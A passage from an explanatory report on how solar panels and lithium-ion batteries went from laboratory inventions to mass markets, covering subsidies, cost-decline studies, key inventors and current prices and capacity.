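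Governments paid for this market. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, estimates that the US space programme and Defense Department bought more than half of the world's solar cells in the 1960s and 1970s. Solar cells were competitive in orbit even when their electricity cost over $200 a kilowatt-hour. These purchases were tiny, but they kept a few manufacturers in business, and the price of cells fell to about $100 a watt by 1970.

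On land, a solar panel needed to cost about $20 a watt to compete with batteries and generators in places without a grid connection. Elliot Berman, an industrial chemist funded by the oil company Exxon, reached that price by early 1973 without any scientific breakthrough. He bought wafers (thin slices of silicon crystal) that chip makers had rejected but that worked well in sunlight. He also left them round instead of trimming them to fit tightly together, and used simpler packaging because his panels didn't have to withstand meteorites or radiation in space.

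Berman's company sold its first panels to oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, which used huge disposable batteries to power their warning lights and horns. By 1980 solar power was standard there. The US Coast Guard was slower, although replacing a buoy's batteries cost more than the buoy. One of its officers, Lloyd Lomer, began testing panels in secret and later had to go over his superiors' heads to get a programme approved. Telecom Australia installed a four-watt system in 1974 and from 1978 ran long chains of telephone and television relays on solar power. Its engineers found that cockatoos ate the silicone covering the cells. Bill Yerkes, an American manufacturer, replaced the silicone with tempered glass, which the rest of the industry adopted.

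The buyers in these markets were oil companies, telephone operators and coast guards. They needed little power, and they bought solar panels to save trips to change batteries or deliver fuel. Invention & Technology gives the total capacity of the world's solar cells in about 1982 as one megawatt. That is probably too low, since by 1980 a typical factory could make a megawatt of panels in a year, but even several megawatts would have been negligible compared with one large power station.

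The oil crisis of 1973 led governments to consider solar power for the grid. The United States spent over a billion dollars on solar cell research between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. Nemet reports that almost all of the twenty most important improvements date from that decade. Energy prices then fell and political interest faded. Manufacturers got through the next ten years or so by selling panels for telephone relays and remote homes, and small cells for calculators, watches and toys. Some also had rich owners. One American manufacturer passed from the oil company ARCO to Siemens and in 2001 to Shell, according to Modern Power Systems' *Photovoltaics come down to earth*.

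None of these customers needed electricity as cheap as the grid's. Stone's *Photovoltaics* (1993) said that bulk solar power still required electricity costing less than 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

### Japan and Germany pay for a larger market

Japan was the first country to create a large market for panels on ordinary, grid-connected homes. From 1994 the government paid about half the cost of a household system, and it cut the subsidy in steps to zero over roughly ten years. By the end, about 250,000 homes had taken part, and the price of a system had fallen by around two-thirds. Nemet argues that the schedule mattered as much as the money, because a factory takes years to pay for itself and investors need to know that customers will still be there later. California had offered generous incentives in the early 1980s, but Nemet considers them less effective because they could disappear suddenly.

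Germany's roof programme of the early 1990s had been very small. In 1999 the government began offering cheap loans for 100,000 solar roofs, and a law of 2000 added a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for electricity that the owner of a panel sends to the grid. Grid operators had to pay about 51 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what households paid for electricity, and they passed the cost on to all their customers. Later installations received less, which encouraged people to buy early and manufacturers to cut costs. German capacity rose from about 0.1 gigawatts in 2000 to about 18 gigawatts in 2010. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.)

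At first, this demand made panels more expensive. Until then the solar industry had relied largely on silicon that chip makers didn't want, and there wasn't enough of it. Solar manufacturers began buying more purified silicon than chip makers in about 2006, and its price surged between 2005 and 2008. Nemet roughly estimates that more expensive materials caused half of the rise in panel prices during this period. The rest probably occurred because subsidised customers were willing to pay more.

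The shortage gave an opening to the American company First Solar, whose panels use a thin film of cadmium telluride instead of silicon. Engel-Cox, Merrill and colleagues report in *Clean energy technology pathways from research to commercialization* that this technology needed nearly 30 years of research before it became a commercial product. First Solar had shown by 2003 that its panels were reliable enough to sell, and won its first German contract in 2004. From the mid-2000s to the mid-2010s its panels had the lowest price per watt, although they were less efficient than silicon ones.

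### Mass production in China

China has been the largest maker of solar panels since 2007. At first its factories exported most of their output, so electricity customers in Germany and other European countries paid for much of their growth. Chinese banks and local governments also helped to finance the factories. When European countries cut their feed-in tariffs, China created its own market with a national feed-in tariff in 2011. Meanwhile, silicon producers had expanded enough to end the shortage. A typical panel factory could make 13 megawatts of panels a year in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012.

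The table gives the price or cost of a watt at different dates. The 2015-dollar figures for 1980, 2001 and 2012 come from the study by Kavlak and colleagues described below, and the other conversions use the US consumer price index.

| Year | Dollars of the time | 2015 dollars | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | $286 | about $2,500 | price of a Bell cell |
| 1970 | $100 | about $610 | price of cells, mostly for space |
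| 1973 | $20 | about $107 | price of panels for use on land, large orders |
| 1980 | | $29.07 | manufacturing cost of silicon panels |
| 2001 | | $4.08 | manufacturing cost of silicon panels |
| 2012 | | $1.08 | manufacturing cost of silicon panels |
| 2017 | about $0.40 | about $0.39 | price of panels |
| 2025 | about $0.10 | about $0.07 | export price of Chinese panels |

IEEE Spectrum gives about $80 a watt for the mid-1970s, four times Berman's 1973 price, presumably because it converted his price into later dollars. Its $300 for the mid-1950s must be in dollars of the time, so comparing the two figures directly greatly understates how far the price fell in those twenty years.

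The most recent price may also be too low to last. Chinese factories can make far more panels than the world buys, and many of their owners have been losing money. pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026) warns that manufacturers of cheap panels may be unable to honour their 25-year warranties.

World demand grew rapidly in the same period. In *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?*, Bunea, Della Posta and colleagues (2019) fitted an extended Bass model to data from 26 countries from 1992 to 2016. The extension allows for temporary shocks that speed up or slow down adoption. In almost every country, most of the growth came from large positive shocks between 2007 and 2016, and their effects soon faded. Bunea and colleagues suggest that subsidies caused the shocks and that some markets became "addicted"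 to incentives. But the model has no separate term for price, so a sudden fall in panel prices would also show up as a shock. For most countries, they also had to take the eventual market size from official targets because the data were insufficient to estimate it.

### Why panels became cheaper

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, made the most detailed attempt to divide up the fall in cost. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for correlations between cost and total production. Kavlak and colleagues instead wrote an engineering formula for the cost of one watt:

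cost per watt = α / (σAηy) × [Avρp + cA + p₀(K/K₀)^(−b)]

The terms inside the square brackets are the costs of making one wafer's share of the panel. The first is the cost of silicon, which is the wafer's area A times the thickness of silicon used v (including what is lost in sawing), times silicon's density ρ and price p. The second is the cost of other materials, such as glass and metal paste, at c per unit of area. The third covers labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. It depends on the factory's yearly output K relative to that of a reference factory, K₀, for which it equals p₀. With b at 0.27, doubling the factory's yearly output cuts this third cost by 17%.

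The fraction outside the brackets converts cost per wafer into cost per watt. In it, σ is the strength of sunlight, η is the panel's efficiency, y is the share of production that passes inspection, and α is the share of the panel's surface that the cells cover. A more efficient panel therefore reduces every kind of cost per watt.

The changes happened together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Making wafers thinner, for example, saves a lot of money when silicon is expensive and little when it is cheap. Kavlak and colleagues calculated an average level for each of the three costs over the period and multiplied it by the change in the logarithm of each factor, which makes the contributions add up to the whole fall in cost. Silicon cost $10.88 a watt in 1980 and $0.56 in 2001, so its average level is (10.88 − 0.56) / (ln 10.88 − ln 0.56), or $3.48. The same calculation gives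 about $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for the costs that depend on factory size, for a total of $12.33. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, and ln(13/8) is 0.486, so better efficiency saved about $12.33 × 0.486, or $5.99. Kavlak and colleagues report $5.96, and the difference is due to rounding.

| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
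| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per wafer area | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer rejects | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs (p₀) | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The last column understates the importance of large factories because it divides up the fall in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. The proportional falls were closer, about sevenfold before 2001 and almost fourfold after. The second fall, from about $4 to $1, brought panels within reach of competing with ordinary power stations, and larger factories were its biggest cause.

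Nemet had used a similar method earlier in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (2005), tracking seven factors from 1975 to 2001 and using average prices in place of costs. He found that larger factories, higher efficiency and cheaper silicon explained most of the fall in costs. For 1980 to 2001, he attributed 46% of the fall to factory size, compared with 8% in the later study. Much of this gap comes from different assumptions. Nemet let all costs fall as factories grew and left out materials other than silicon, while Kavlak and colleagues applied the effect of size only to labour, equipment and similar costs. Efficiency was important in both studies, but how much factory size mattered before 2001 remains unclear from their results.

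Kavlak and colleagues then grouped the same changes by the activity behind them. They attributed 59% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 to research and development, 22% to economies of scale, 7% to learning by doing (small improvements that come from repeating routine production) and the rest to other causes. This grouping required judgement. For instance, they credited thinner wafers to research, although factory workers may have contributed too.

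*Technological Development and Innovation; Selected Policy Implications* (Benson, 2012) examined 2,484 solar patents from 1961 to 2011 and found that the most cited ones drew on scientific papers no more often than the others. It concluded that the data do not support crediting most of the progress in solar technology to breakthroughs.

Kavlak and colleagues also estimate that policies to enlarge the market caused about 60% of the fall in cost. This figure combines the effects of economies of scale, learning by doing and half of all research, which they assume private firms did because they expected to sell more panels. If private research had no effect on cost, the share would be about a third. In both cases they attribute the whole market to governments, although panels were also bought without subsidies for calculators, oil platforms and telephone relays. The 60% is therefore better read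 as the share of the fall that depended on a growing market, whether or not governments paid for that growth.

Besides panels, owners of solar power systems have to pay for mounting, wiring, labour and an inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current. As a result, an installed system in the United States still cost $6.20 a watt in 2010, down from over $10 in 1998, according to Nemet's 2012 study.

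### Solar power today

World solar capacity was close to 3,000 gigawatts at the end of 2025. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026), from IEA PVPS, a research programme linked to the International Energy Agency (IEA), counts 2,276 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 698 gigawatts of new panels in 2025. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026), from the European Commission's research centre, gives a similar total of just over 2,950 gigawatts. The IEA itself counts only about 2,800 gigawatts, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). Part of the uncertainty concerns China, which has about half of the total. IEA PVPS puts Chinese capacity at 1,464 gigawatts, more than the government reports.

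Solar capacity has grown very fast since about 2015, much faster than official forecasters expected. The world took until late 2022 to install its first terawatt, two more years to install the second, and little more than a year to install most of the third. European Commission figures show that investment in solar power fell by 11.5% in 2025 while new capacity rose by over 15%, so each new gigawatt cost almost a quarter less than in 2024.

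Solar's share of electricity is smaller than its capacity suggests, because panels produce nothing at night and little in bad weather. In 2025 they generated 2,778 terawatt-hours, or 8.7% of the 31,779 the world used, according to figures from the think tank Ember in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). pv magazine's figure of 10.5% for 2026 is the share that all the panels installed by the end of 2025 could in theory supply over a full year. By the same measure, solar could meet more than 10% of demand in 35 countries, up from 18 in 2023.

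In a growing number of countries, permits and the wait for a grid connection now hold up solar developers more than the price of panels does, pv magazine reports. On sunny days, some grids receive more solar power than they can use, so operators switch panels off or electricity prices fall below zero. The trade association SolarPower Europe expects the world to add 612 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2026, down from 664 in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*.

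### Could cheap solar power have come sooner?

If a larger market made panels cheap, governments could perhaps have saved decades by creating one earlier. Nobody can test this directly, but past costs give some idea of when a subsidy could have worked.

A one-gigawatt solar programme would have been hopeless in the 1950s. At $286 a watt, the cells would have cost $286 billion, more than half of America's yearly national income at the time. Large orders would have lowered the price, but manufacturers were still learning to purify silicon and grow good crystals. Chip makers did most of that work over the next two decades because they had customers who would pay for it. Berman's panels, sold at $20 a watt in 1973, relied on wafers that chip makers had rejected.

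By 1980 a large programme was conceivable but still very expensive. The panels for one gigawatt would have cost $29 billion in 2015 dollars, compared with $4 billion in 2001. Silicon would also have been scarce. Dividing the silicon cost in Kavlak and colleagues' study by the price of silicon gives about 86 grams of purified silicon per watt of panels in 1980, 16 grams in 2001 and 5 grams in 2012. One gigawatt would therefore have required about 86,000 tonnes in 1980, when the world made only a few thousand tonnes a year. When demand outran the supply of silicon during the later German boom, much of the extra money went into higher prices for a few years.

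There is a much stronger case that the delay was avoidable after 1985. Almost all of the most important technical improvements existed by then, but Japan did not start its household programme until 1994 and Germany did not pass its tariff law until 2000. Factories stayed small in the meantime, for no obvious technical reason. Once a large market appeared, silicon producers expanded within a few years. Engineering firms also began to build machines specifically for solar factories, which Nemet attributes to the scale of German production.

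The objection that solar depended on the chip industry is weaker for this later period. Solar manufacturers borrowed a great deal from chipmakers, including cheap silicon and methods of slicing and processing it. But Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry caused at most 23% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. This is an upper limit because it includes the whole contribution of silicon prices, wafer size and the remaining changes in factory costs, although the solar industry itself was responsible for some of these. The wire saws that cut silicon into wafers came from the makers of radial tyres, not from the chip industry. First Solar's panels used no silicon wafers, although they were not ready for sale until 2003.

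An earlier programme would still have cost more for each panel. Panels cost about $10 a watt in the late 1980s, according to IEEE Spectrum, so a German-style tariff then might have had to pay twice as much per kilowatt-hour as the law of 2000 did. Oil and gas were also cheap in the late 1980s, and few voters were worried about climate change. The programme would also have had to last long enough to give manufacturers a reason to build large factories. California's incentives of the early 1980s came at about the right time but did not give them that reason.

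If a steady programme like Japan's or Germany's had begun in the mid-1980s, solar power might have become cheap about ten years earlier. The previous three decades would have been much harder to shorten, because crystals, silicon purification and cell efficiency all had to improve before public money could buy more than a few expensive panels.

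## How did lithium-ion batteries get from the laboratory to phones and then cars?

The lithium-ion battery took much longer to work safely than the silicon solar cell, which worked from the start and then had to become cheaper. The battery was slower because researchers in several countries invented its parts separately between the early 1970s and 1990. The Japanese electronics company Sony began selling it in 1991, and within about ten years it became the standard battery in portable electronics. Electric cars did not reach a fifth of the world's new car sales until 2024.

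### How the cell works

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two solid electrodes. Both have atom-sized gaps, usually between flat layers, where lithium ions (atoms that have lost an electron) can enter and leave without doing much damage. Chemists call this intercalation. In Sony's design, the positive electrode, or cathode, was lithium cobalt oxide, and the negative electrode, or anode, was carbon. The electrolyte, a liquid containing a lithium salt, carried ions between them but not electrons. A thin, porous plastic sheet, the separator, kept the electrodes from touching and short-circuiting the cell.

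A new cell has all its lithium in the cathode. The charger pulls electrons out of the cathode and pushes them through a wire into the anode, and lithium ions cross the electrolyte to join them. Cobalt oxide attracts lithium much more strongly than carbon does, so the ions go back when the battery is in use. The electrons can't cross the electrolyte and have to return through the phone or motor, which they power on the way. Chemists write this as

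LiCoO₂ + 6C ⇌ Li₁₋ₓCoO₂ + LiₓC₆

where charging runs from left to right and x is the share of the lithium that moves, in practice 50 to 60%.

The energy a cell delivers is the charge that moves multiplied by the voltage. Older rechargeable batteries use water-based electrolytes. Water breaks apart at higher voltages, so nickel cells give only about 1.2 volts and lead cells about 2. Lithium gives up its electron so readily that a cell can reach 4 volts, and it is also the lightest metal. But lithium reacts with water, so researchers needed other solvents, and from the late 1950s they found suitable ones among organic liquids called carbonates.

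### Exxon's lithium-metal battery

The oil company Exxon, which also funded Elliot Berman's solar panels, hired the chemist Stanley Whittingham in 1972. According to Inside Climate News' *Nobel Prize in Chemistry Honors 3 Who Enabled a ‘Fossil Fuel-Free World’*, the company feared that oil would run out, and it let him work on anything related to energy except petroleum and chemicals. Whittingham was studying how added ions changed the conductivity of tantalum disulfide when he noticed that the reaction released a lot of energy. He switched to titanium disulfide, a similar but much lighter material, and used it as the cathode of a lithium battery.

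Titanium disulfide swells by less than 10% as lithium enters and returns to its original shape when the lithium leaves. This removed one fault of earlier rechargeable batteries, whose electrodes reacted with the electrolyte and gradually broke down. Whittingham described a working cell of about 2.5 volts in 1976.

The anode was still metallic lithium, which caused fires. During recharging, lithium settled unevenly on the metal and grew into thin whiskers, called dendrites, which short-circuited the cell if they reached the other electrode. The fire brigade put out several fires at Exxon's laboratory and eventually threatened to charge for the special chemicals it used, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They developed the world’s most powerful battery* (2019).

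Exxon replaced the pure lithium with a safer lithium-aluminium alloy and made small batteries for a Swiss manufacturer of solar-powered clocks. *The Origins of the Lithium Battery* (Whittingham, 2019) reports that a demonstration clock from 1977 was still running 42 years later. But Exxon wanted to power cars, and its largest cells held 45 watt-hours, while even a small electric car needs about 500 times as much.

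Accounts of why Exxon gave up differ. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' technical history, *Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2019), attributes the decision to the dendrites. The Academy's popular account attributes it to the fall in the oil price in the early 1980s, which led Exxon to cut costs. Titanium disulfide was also expensive, at about $1,000 a kilogram, and gave off poisonous gas on contact with moisture. These explanations are compatible, because a car would have needed hundreds of large cells instead of the one small cell in a clock, any of them could start a fire, and cheap oil removed the reason to spend years making them safe. Exxon licensed the technology to three companies in different parts of the world.

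The Canadian company Moli Energy also used lithium metal, with a cathode of molybdenum disulfide made from local ore, and its batteries powered Japanese mobile phones. On 10 August 1989 one of these phones caught fire and caused minor burns to its user, according to Electric Autonomy's *New lessons from the epic story of Moli Energy* (2020). A recall of ten thousand phones followed. Moli first attributed the fire to a short circuit caused by damage during manufacturing. The recall helped turn researchers towards heavier but safer anodes, although developers of solid-state batteries are still trying to make lithium metal safe.

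### Cobalt oxide and carbon

Whittingham's cathode contained no lithium when new, so the anode had to supply it, which made lithium metal hard to replace. John Goodenough's group at Oxford solved this problem in 1980 while looking for a higher voltage. Goodenough reasoned that an oxide would attract lithium more strongly than a sulfide, and lithium cobalt oxide gave about 4 volts, nearly twice as much as Whittingham's titanium disulfide. It also contained lithium from the start, so a manufacturer could assemble the battery uncharged, with an anode that held no lithium. Ned Godshall and colleagues at Stanford reported similar work at about the same time. Both groups still used lithium metal as the anode in their tests.

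Graphite, a form of carbon made of flat layers, was an obvious candidate for the anode. Jürgen Besenhard showed in Munich in 1974 that lithium could enter it, but molecules of the liquid electrolyte also entered and split the layers apart. In the early 1980s Rachid Yazami avoided this by using a solid polymer electrolyte. He showed that graphite could take up and release lithium repeatedly, though such polymers carried ions too slowly for most practical batteries.

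Akira Yoshino, of the Japanese chemical company Asahi Kasei, began in 1981 with an anode of polyacetylene, a plastic that conducts electricity, but he couldn't find a cathode to go with it because the known cathode materials contained no lithium. Yoshino (2019) recalled in *Brief History and Future of the Lithium-Ion Battery* that he read Goodenough's two-year-old paper while clearing his office on the last working day of 1982. Early in 1983 he had a working cell in a test tube.

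Polyacetylene deteriorated in heat, and its low density would have made the battery bulky. Carbon is much denser, but every sample Yoshino obtained from manufacturers failed. Then he learned that another division of Asahi Kasei was developing a new carbon fibre. It had enough crystalline order to take up lithium, but not so much that the electrolyte destroyed it. He filed a patent on the combination of carbon and cobalt oxide in 1985. The group later settled on petroleum coke, a by-product of oil refining in which disordered carbon surrounds small crystals and seems to keep them from splitting.

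Yoshino tested the battery's safety at a site that Asahi Kasei used for explosives. A cell containing lithium metal began to burn fiercely within 20 seconds after a steel weight smashed it. The new cell, which held its lithium in carbon, showed no sign of danger an hour after the same treatment. The carbon added weight and volume. Whittingham calculates that holding 7 grams of lithium requires 72 grams of carbon, and that carbon takes up half the volume of a cell.

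### Sony's tape machines

Yoshino's laboratory design was still hard to manufacture. Asahi Kasei had never made rechargeable batteries and lacked the equipment to coat and wind electrodes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Asahi Kasei Struggles with Commercialization*. Each electrode is a thin metal foil coated evenly with powder. The manufacturer places the separator between the two electrodes and winds the layers into a tight roll to fit a large electrode area into a small can.

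Sony already knew how to apply a similar coating because it made magnetic recording tape, a plastic film evenly coated with metal-oxide powder. The popularity of compact discs had left it with more tape-making equipment than it needed. Managers in its battery division realised that these machines could coat electrodes instead, according to 1440, a digest site that summarises an *IEEE Spectrum* article. This saved Sony much of the cost of new equipment. Coating and winding remain the standard way to make lithium-ion cells.

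The machines may not have saved much time, because Sony reached the market less than a year before Asahi Kasei, which had formed a joint venture with Toshiba. Sources disagree about the first product. An article published by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan says it was a battery for a Handycam camcorder, whereas Murata, the successor to Sony's battery business, mentions mobile phones.

Sony's first cells stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram and 200 per litre. Graphite could hold more lithium than coke, and at about this time researchers found they could use it if the solvent was ethylene carbonate. They had mostly ignored ethylene carbonate because it is solid at room temperature and has to be mixed with liquids. On the first charge, some of the electrolyte breaks down and leaves a thin film on the graphite. Lithium ions can pass through the film but the solvent can't, so the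 graphite's layers stay intact. Jeff Dahn and two colleagues at Moli Energy submitted a paper on this in October 1989, two months after the phone fire. Graphite cells soon stored about 400 watt-hours per litre, twice as much as Sony's first cells.

### Why camcorders and phones could pay more

Lithium-ion cells cost roughly $7,500 per kilowatt-hour in 1991, in 2018 dollars. A camcorder needs very little energy, and the cells in a 10-watt-hour battery (a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour) would have cost about $75. The cells in a small electric car's 24-kilowatt-hour battery would have cost $180,000.

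Lithium-ion batteries cost more, but they had advantages that buyers of portable devices noticed every day. Sony advertised its batteries as about 30% smaller and 35% lighter than nickel-cadmium ones of the same capacity, according to Pen Based Computing's *Sony Expands Line-Up of Lithium-Ion Batteries*. Users could also recharge lithium-ion batteries at any time, whereas nickel-cadmium batteries lost capacity unless users drained them completely before charging.

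Lithium-ion's higher voltage also mattered in phones. The portable phones of the mid-1980s weighed about 3 kilograms and hung from a shoulder strap. Handheld models followed in the early 1990s. Their analogue circuits ran at 5.5 volts, which took five nickel-metal hydride cells or two lithium-ion cells, and the two types shared the market for a few years. The digital phones that came next needed only 3 volts, which still took three nickel cells but only one lithium-ion cell, so phones using lithium-ion could be simpler and smaller. Yoshino says that phone makers soon switched completely, and dates the resulting boom in mobile devices from about 1995. Lithium-ion batteries therefore succeeded partly because chip designers had, for other reasons, lowered the voltage that phones needed.

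By 1998 lithium-ion batteries made up half of rechargeable battery sales for portable devices, but they still had safety problems. In 2006 a failure rate of one in 200,000 led to a recall of almost six million packs with Sony cells, according to Battery University. At that rate, about 30 of them would have failed. Sony explained that microscopic metal particles could occasionally touch other parts of the cell. The recall was hundreds of times larger than the one that had hurt Moli, but by then laptop makers had no comparable battery to go back to.

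### How fast prices fell, and why

Published estimates of how fast cell prices fell used to range from 8.8% to 29% a year. Extrapolating them gave dates between 2009 and 2027 for cells to reach $75 per kilowatt-hour. To narrow this range, Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, collected 90 data series on prices, production, patents and performance, traced them to their original sources where they could, and corrected them for inflation. They then combined the most reliable price series, keeping cylindrical cells separate from the average of all shapes.

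By their estimate, cells became about 97% cheaper between 1991 and 2018. From 1992 to 2016 the price fell by an average of 13% a year, which halves it about every five years. They also estimated the learning rate, which is the percentage by which the price falls each time cumulative production doubles. To do this, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the price and of the cumulative number of cells produced. If the line has slope a, each doubling multiplies the price by 2^a, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^a. The slope for all cells was about −0.33, which gives a learning rate of 20%.

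For cylindrical cells alone the learning rate was 24%, although their price fell by almost the same percentage each year as the price of all lithium-ion cells. Production of cylindrical cells had grown less, so the fall was spread over fewer doublings. Ziegler and Trancik could also obtain a wide range of learning rates from a single set of prices and production figures by changing the start and end dates.

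Price per kilowatt-hour also leaves out part of the improvement. The best cells on sale stored about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 and over 700 in 2018. When Ziegler and Trancik divided the price by energy density as well, the yearly improvement rose from 13% to 17% and the learning rate from 20% to 27%. They gave compactness and capacity equal weight because they had no data on buyers' preferences. That assumption suits phones better than stationary batteries, for which compactness matters less.

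None of these fits shows what made cells cheaper. Time, cumulative production and cumulative patents all rose together, so each fits the price about equally well. Some of the data came from consultants who may have copied one another, so there may be fewer independent series than it appears.

In *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (2021), Ziegler, Song and Trancik studied why the batteries became cheaper, using the method Kavlak and colleagues had applied to solar panels. Between the late 1990s and early 2010s, about 38% of the fall in cost came from packing more charge into each cell, and 18% from cheaper cathode materials. They attributed more than half of the fall to research and development, mostly in chemistry and materials, and ranked economies of scale second.

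Judging by the 38%, phone and laptop makers seem to have helped electric cars unintentionally. They wanted smaller batteries, and a cell that holds more charge also needs less foil, separator, casing and factory time per kilowatt-hour.

### From laptops to cars

Exxon first had cars in mind as a large market for the battery, but they were the last large market it reached. In 1990 California ordered large carmakers to start selling zero-emission cars by 1998, but later relaxed the rule. General Motors' EV1, introduced in 1996, used lead-acid batteries at first. Sony and Nissan announced a lithium-ion car the same year, the FEV II, with a range of 124 miles (200 kilometres), but it could not have sold widely at the prices of the time.

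Tesla started with a sports car, the Roadster, whose buyers would pay over $100,000. The 2006 prototype ran on 6,831 small cells of the type used in laptops, enough for about a thousand computers. Tesla could buy these cells because the electronics industry was already making them in huge numbers.

Nissan began mass-producing the Leaf, an ordinary family car, in 2010. The average price of a battery pack (the cells together with their housing and electronics) has since fallen by 92% after inflation, to $117 per kilowatt-hour, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). That implies a 2010 price of nearly $1,500 per kilowatt-hour in today's dollars, at which the Leaf's 24-kilowatt-hour battery would have cost about $35,000, as much as many complete cars. Nissan presumably paid less than the average, but the battery still made the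 car expensive, and the range was short. Sales of electric cars were below expectations for several years.

Governments paid part of the difference. American buyers could claim a tax credit of up to $7,500, and China subsidised electric cars from about 2010. Yoshino says growth accelerated in 2015 because of strict Chinese environmental rules that took effect in 2018, and that hesitant European carmakers then quickly changed course. The rules can explain the growth before 2018 only if manufacturers were preparing for them, so the subsidies probably mattered more at first.

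In 2017 cars overtook portable electronics as a market for lithium-ion batteries, measured by capacity. World production grew from 19 gigawatt-hours in 2010 to about 160 in 2019, according to FCCJ. By 2020 China had about three-quarters of the world's manufacturing capacity.

Chinese manufacturers also made wide use of a cheaper cathode material, iron phosphate, which Goodenough and colleagues proposed in 1996. It is more stable and contains no cobalt, which is scarce and expensive and comes partly from mines in Congo that use child labour. But its voltage is somewhat lower, so a battery of the same capacity is larger and heavier, and at first it conducted electricity poorly. Yet-Ming Chiang's group at MIT improved the material from 2002 by adding small amounts of other metals and then making the particles less than 100 nanometres across. Phone makers had little reason to accept a bulkier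 battery, but many car buyers would give up some range for a lower price. By 2024, almost three decades after Goodenough's proposal, iron-phosphate batteries made up nearly half of the electric-car battery market, according to the International Energy Agency.

### Prices and sales today

Analysts have often named $100 per kilowatt-hour as the pack price at which electric cars could compete with petrol cars without subsidies. This is a rough guide, since the real threshold depends on battery size and the prices of fuel and electricity. Electric-car packs are now close to that price, averaging $104 per kilowatt-hour in a December 2026 survey by the research firm BloombergNEF. At that average, a 60-kilowatt-hour pack costs about $6,200.

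The survey nevertheless recorded a rise. The average price of all packs went up by 5% in 2026, to $117, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). It had risen only once before since the survey began in 2010, in 2022. Packs for electric vehicles rose by 2%, while those for stationary storage, such as batteries connected to the grid, rose by 23% to $89. (The overall average is higher than either figure, presumably because it includes more expensive packs for other uses.)

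| Region | Average pack price, 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | $88 per kWh | +2% |
| Europe | $130 per kWh | −4% |
| North America | $145 per kWh | +16% |

Tariffs and local manufacturing requirements raised prices in North America, while European buyers had easier access to cheap Chinese batteries, according to IT之家's *BNEF：2026年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* (2026). China introduced a tax on lithium-ion batteries and reduced tax refunds for exporters. Demand for storage was also very strong. BloombergNEF forecasts that the storage market will keep growing for a decade, according to Colthorpe's *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026* (2026). It expects pack prices to fall again in 2027, and its analyst Evelina Stoikou told reporters that such short-term pressures rarely change the trend over five to ten years.

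Even after their price rose sharply, storage packs were cheaper than car packs. Ziegler and Trancik suggested in 2020 that batteries might fall in price faster in uses where size and weight matter less. The 2026 prices fit that idea but don't prove it, because car packs also have to deliver high power and survive crashes.

Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up about 4% of new car sales worldwide in 2020, 14% in 2022 and more than 20% in 2024, when sales exceeded 17 million. These figures come from the International Energy Agency, whose *Global EV Outlook 2025* projected that the share would exceed a quarter in 2025. In China, almost half of the new cars sold in 2024 were electric. But cars last many years, so only about 4% of those on the world's roads were electric at the end of 2024.

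### Counting the years

The table shows how many years the lithium-ion battery took, depending on where the count starts and ends.

| End of the count | From 1965 (NASA cell) | From 1976 (Whittingham's cell) | From 1980 (cobalt oxide) | From 1985 (carbon anode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991: first sale | 26 | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| 1998: half of rechargeable battery sales for portable devices | 33 | 22 | 18 | 13 |
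| 2006: a fifth of the capacity in use in 2016 | 41 | 30 | 26 | 21 |
| 2017: more capacity sold for cars than for portable electronics | 52 | 41 | 37 | 32 |
| 2024: electric cars pass a fifth of new car sales | 59 | 48 | 44 | 39 |

The earliest possible starting date, 1965, is the weakest, because NASA's cell from that year combined lithium metal with copper fluoride, and the battery Sony later sold used neither. Whittingham's cell had a cathode that worked on the same principle as Sony's, but its anode did not. Goodenough's cobalt oxide was only an electrode and still needed a battery that could use it.

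The first complete cells in which lithium ions moved between two host materials came slightly later. Bruno Scrosati and a colleague in Rome tested one with tungsten dioxide and titanium disulfide in 1980, and Yoshino built one with cobalt oxide in 1983. The delay from invention to market was 11 years if counted from the 1980 cell, or 8 years if counted from the 1983 cell. Yoshino's 1985 design is the best starting point for the battery that people bought, but counting from there leaves out most of the work on the cathode.

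Works in Progress' *Getting materials out of the lab* (2024) counts about 40 years from the NASA cell to the mid-2000s, when most people had begun to use lithium-ion batteries. It compares this with the 50 years between the discovery of high-performance carbon fibre and the first airliner made mostly of it, and suggests that new materials may generally need 40 to 50 years to become useful beyond their first niches. The battery is weak support for such a rule because the delay depends heavily on the start and end points chosen. It is 13 years from Yoshino's carbon anode to half of rechargeable battery sales for portable devices, and 59 years from the NASA cell to a fifth of new car sales.

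## Why did LEDs take so long to light homes?

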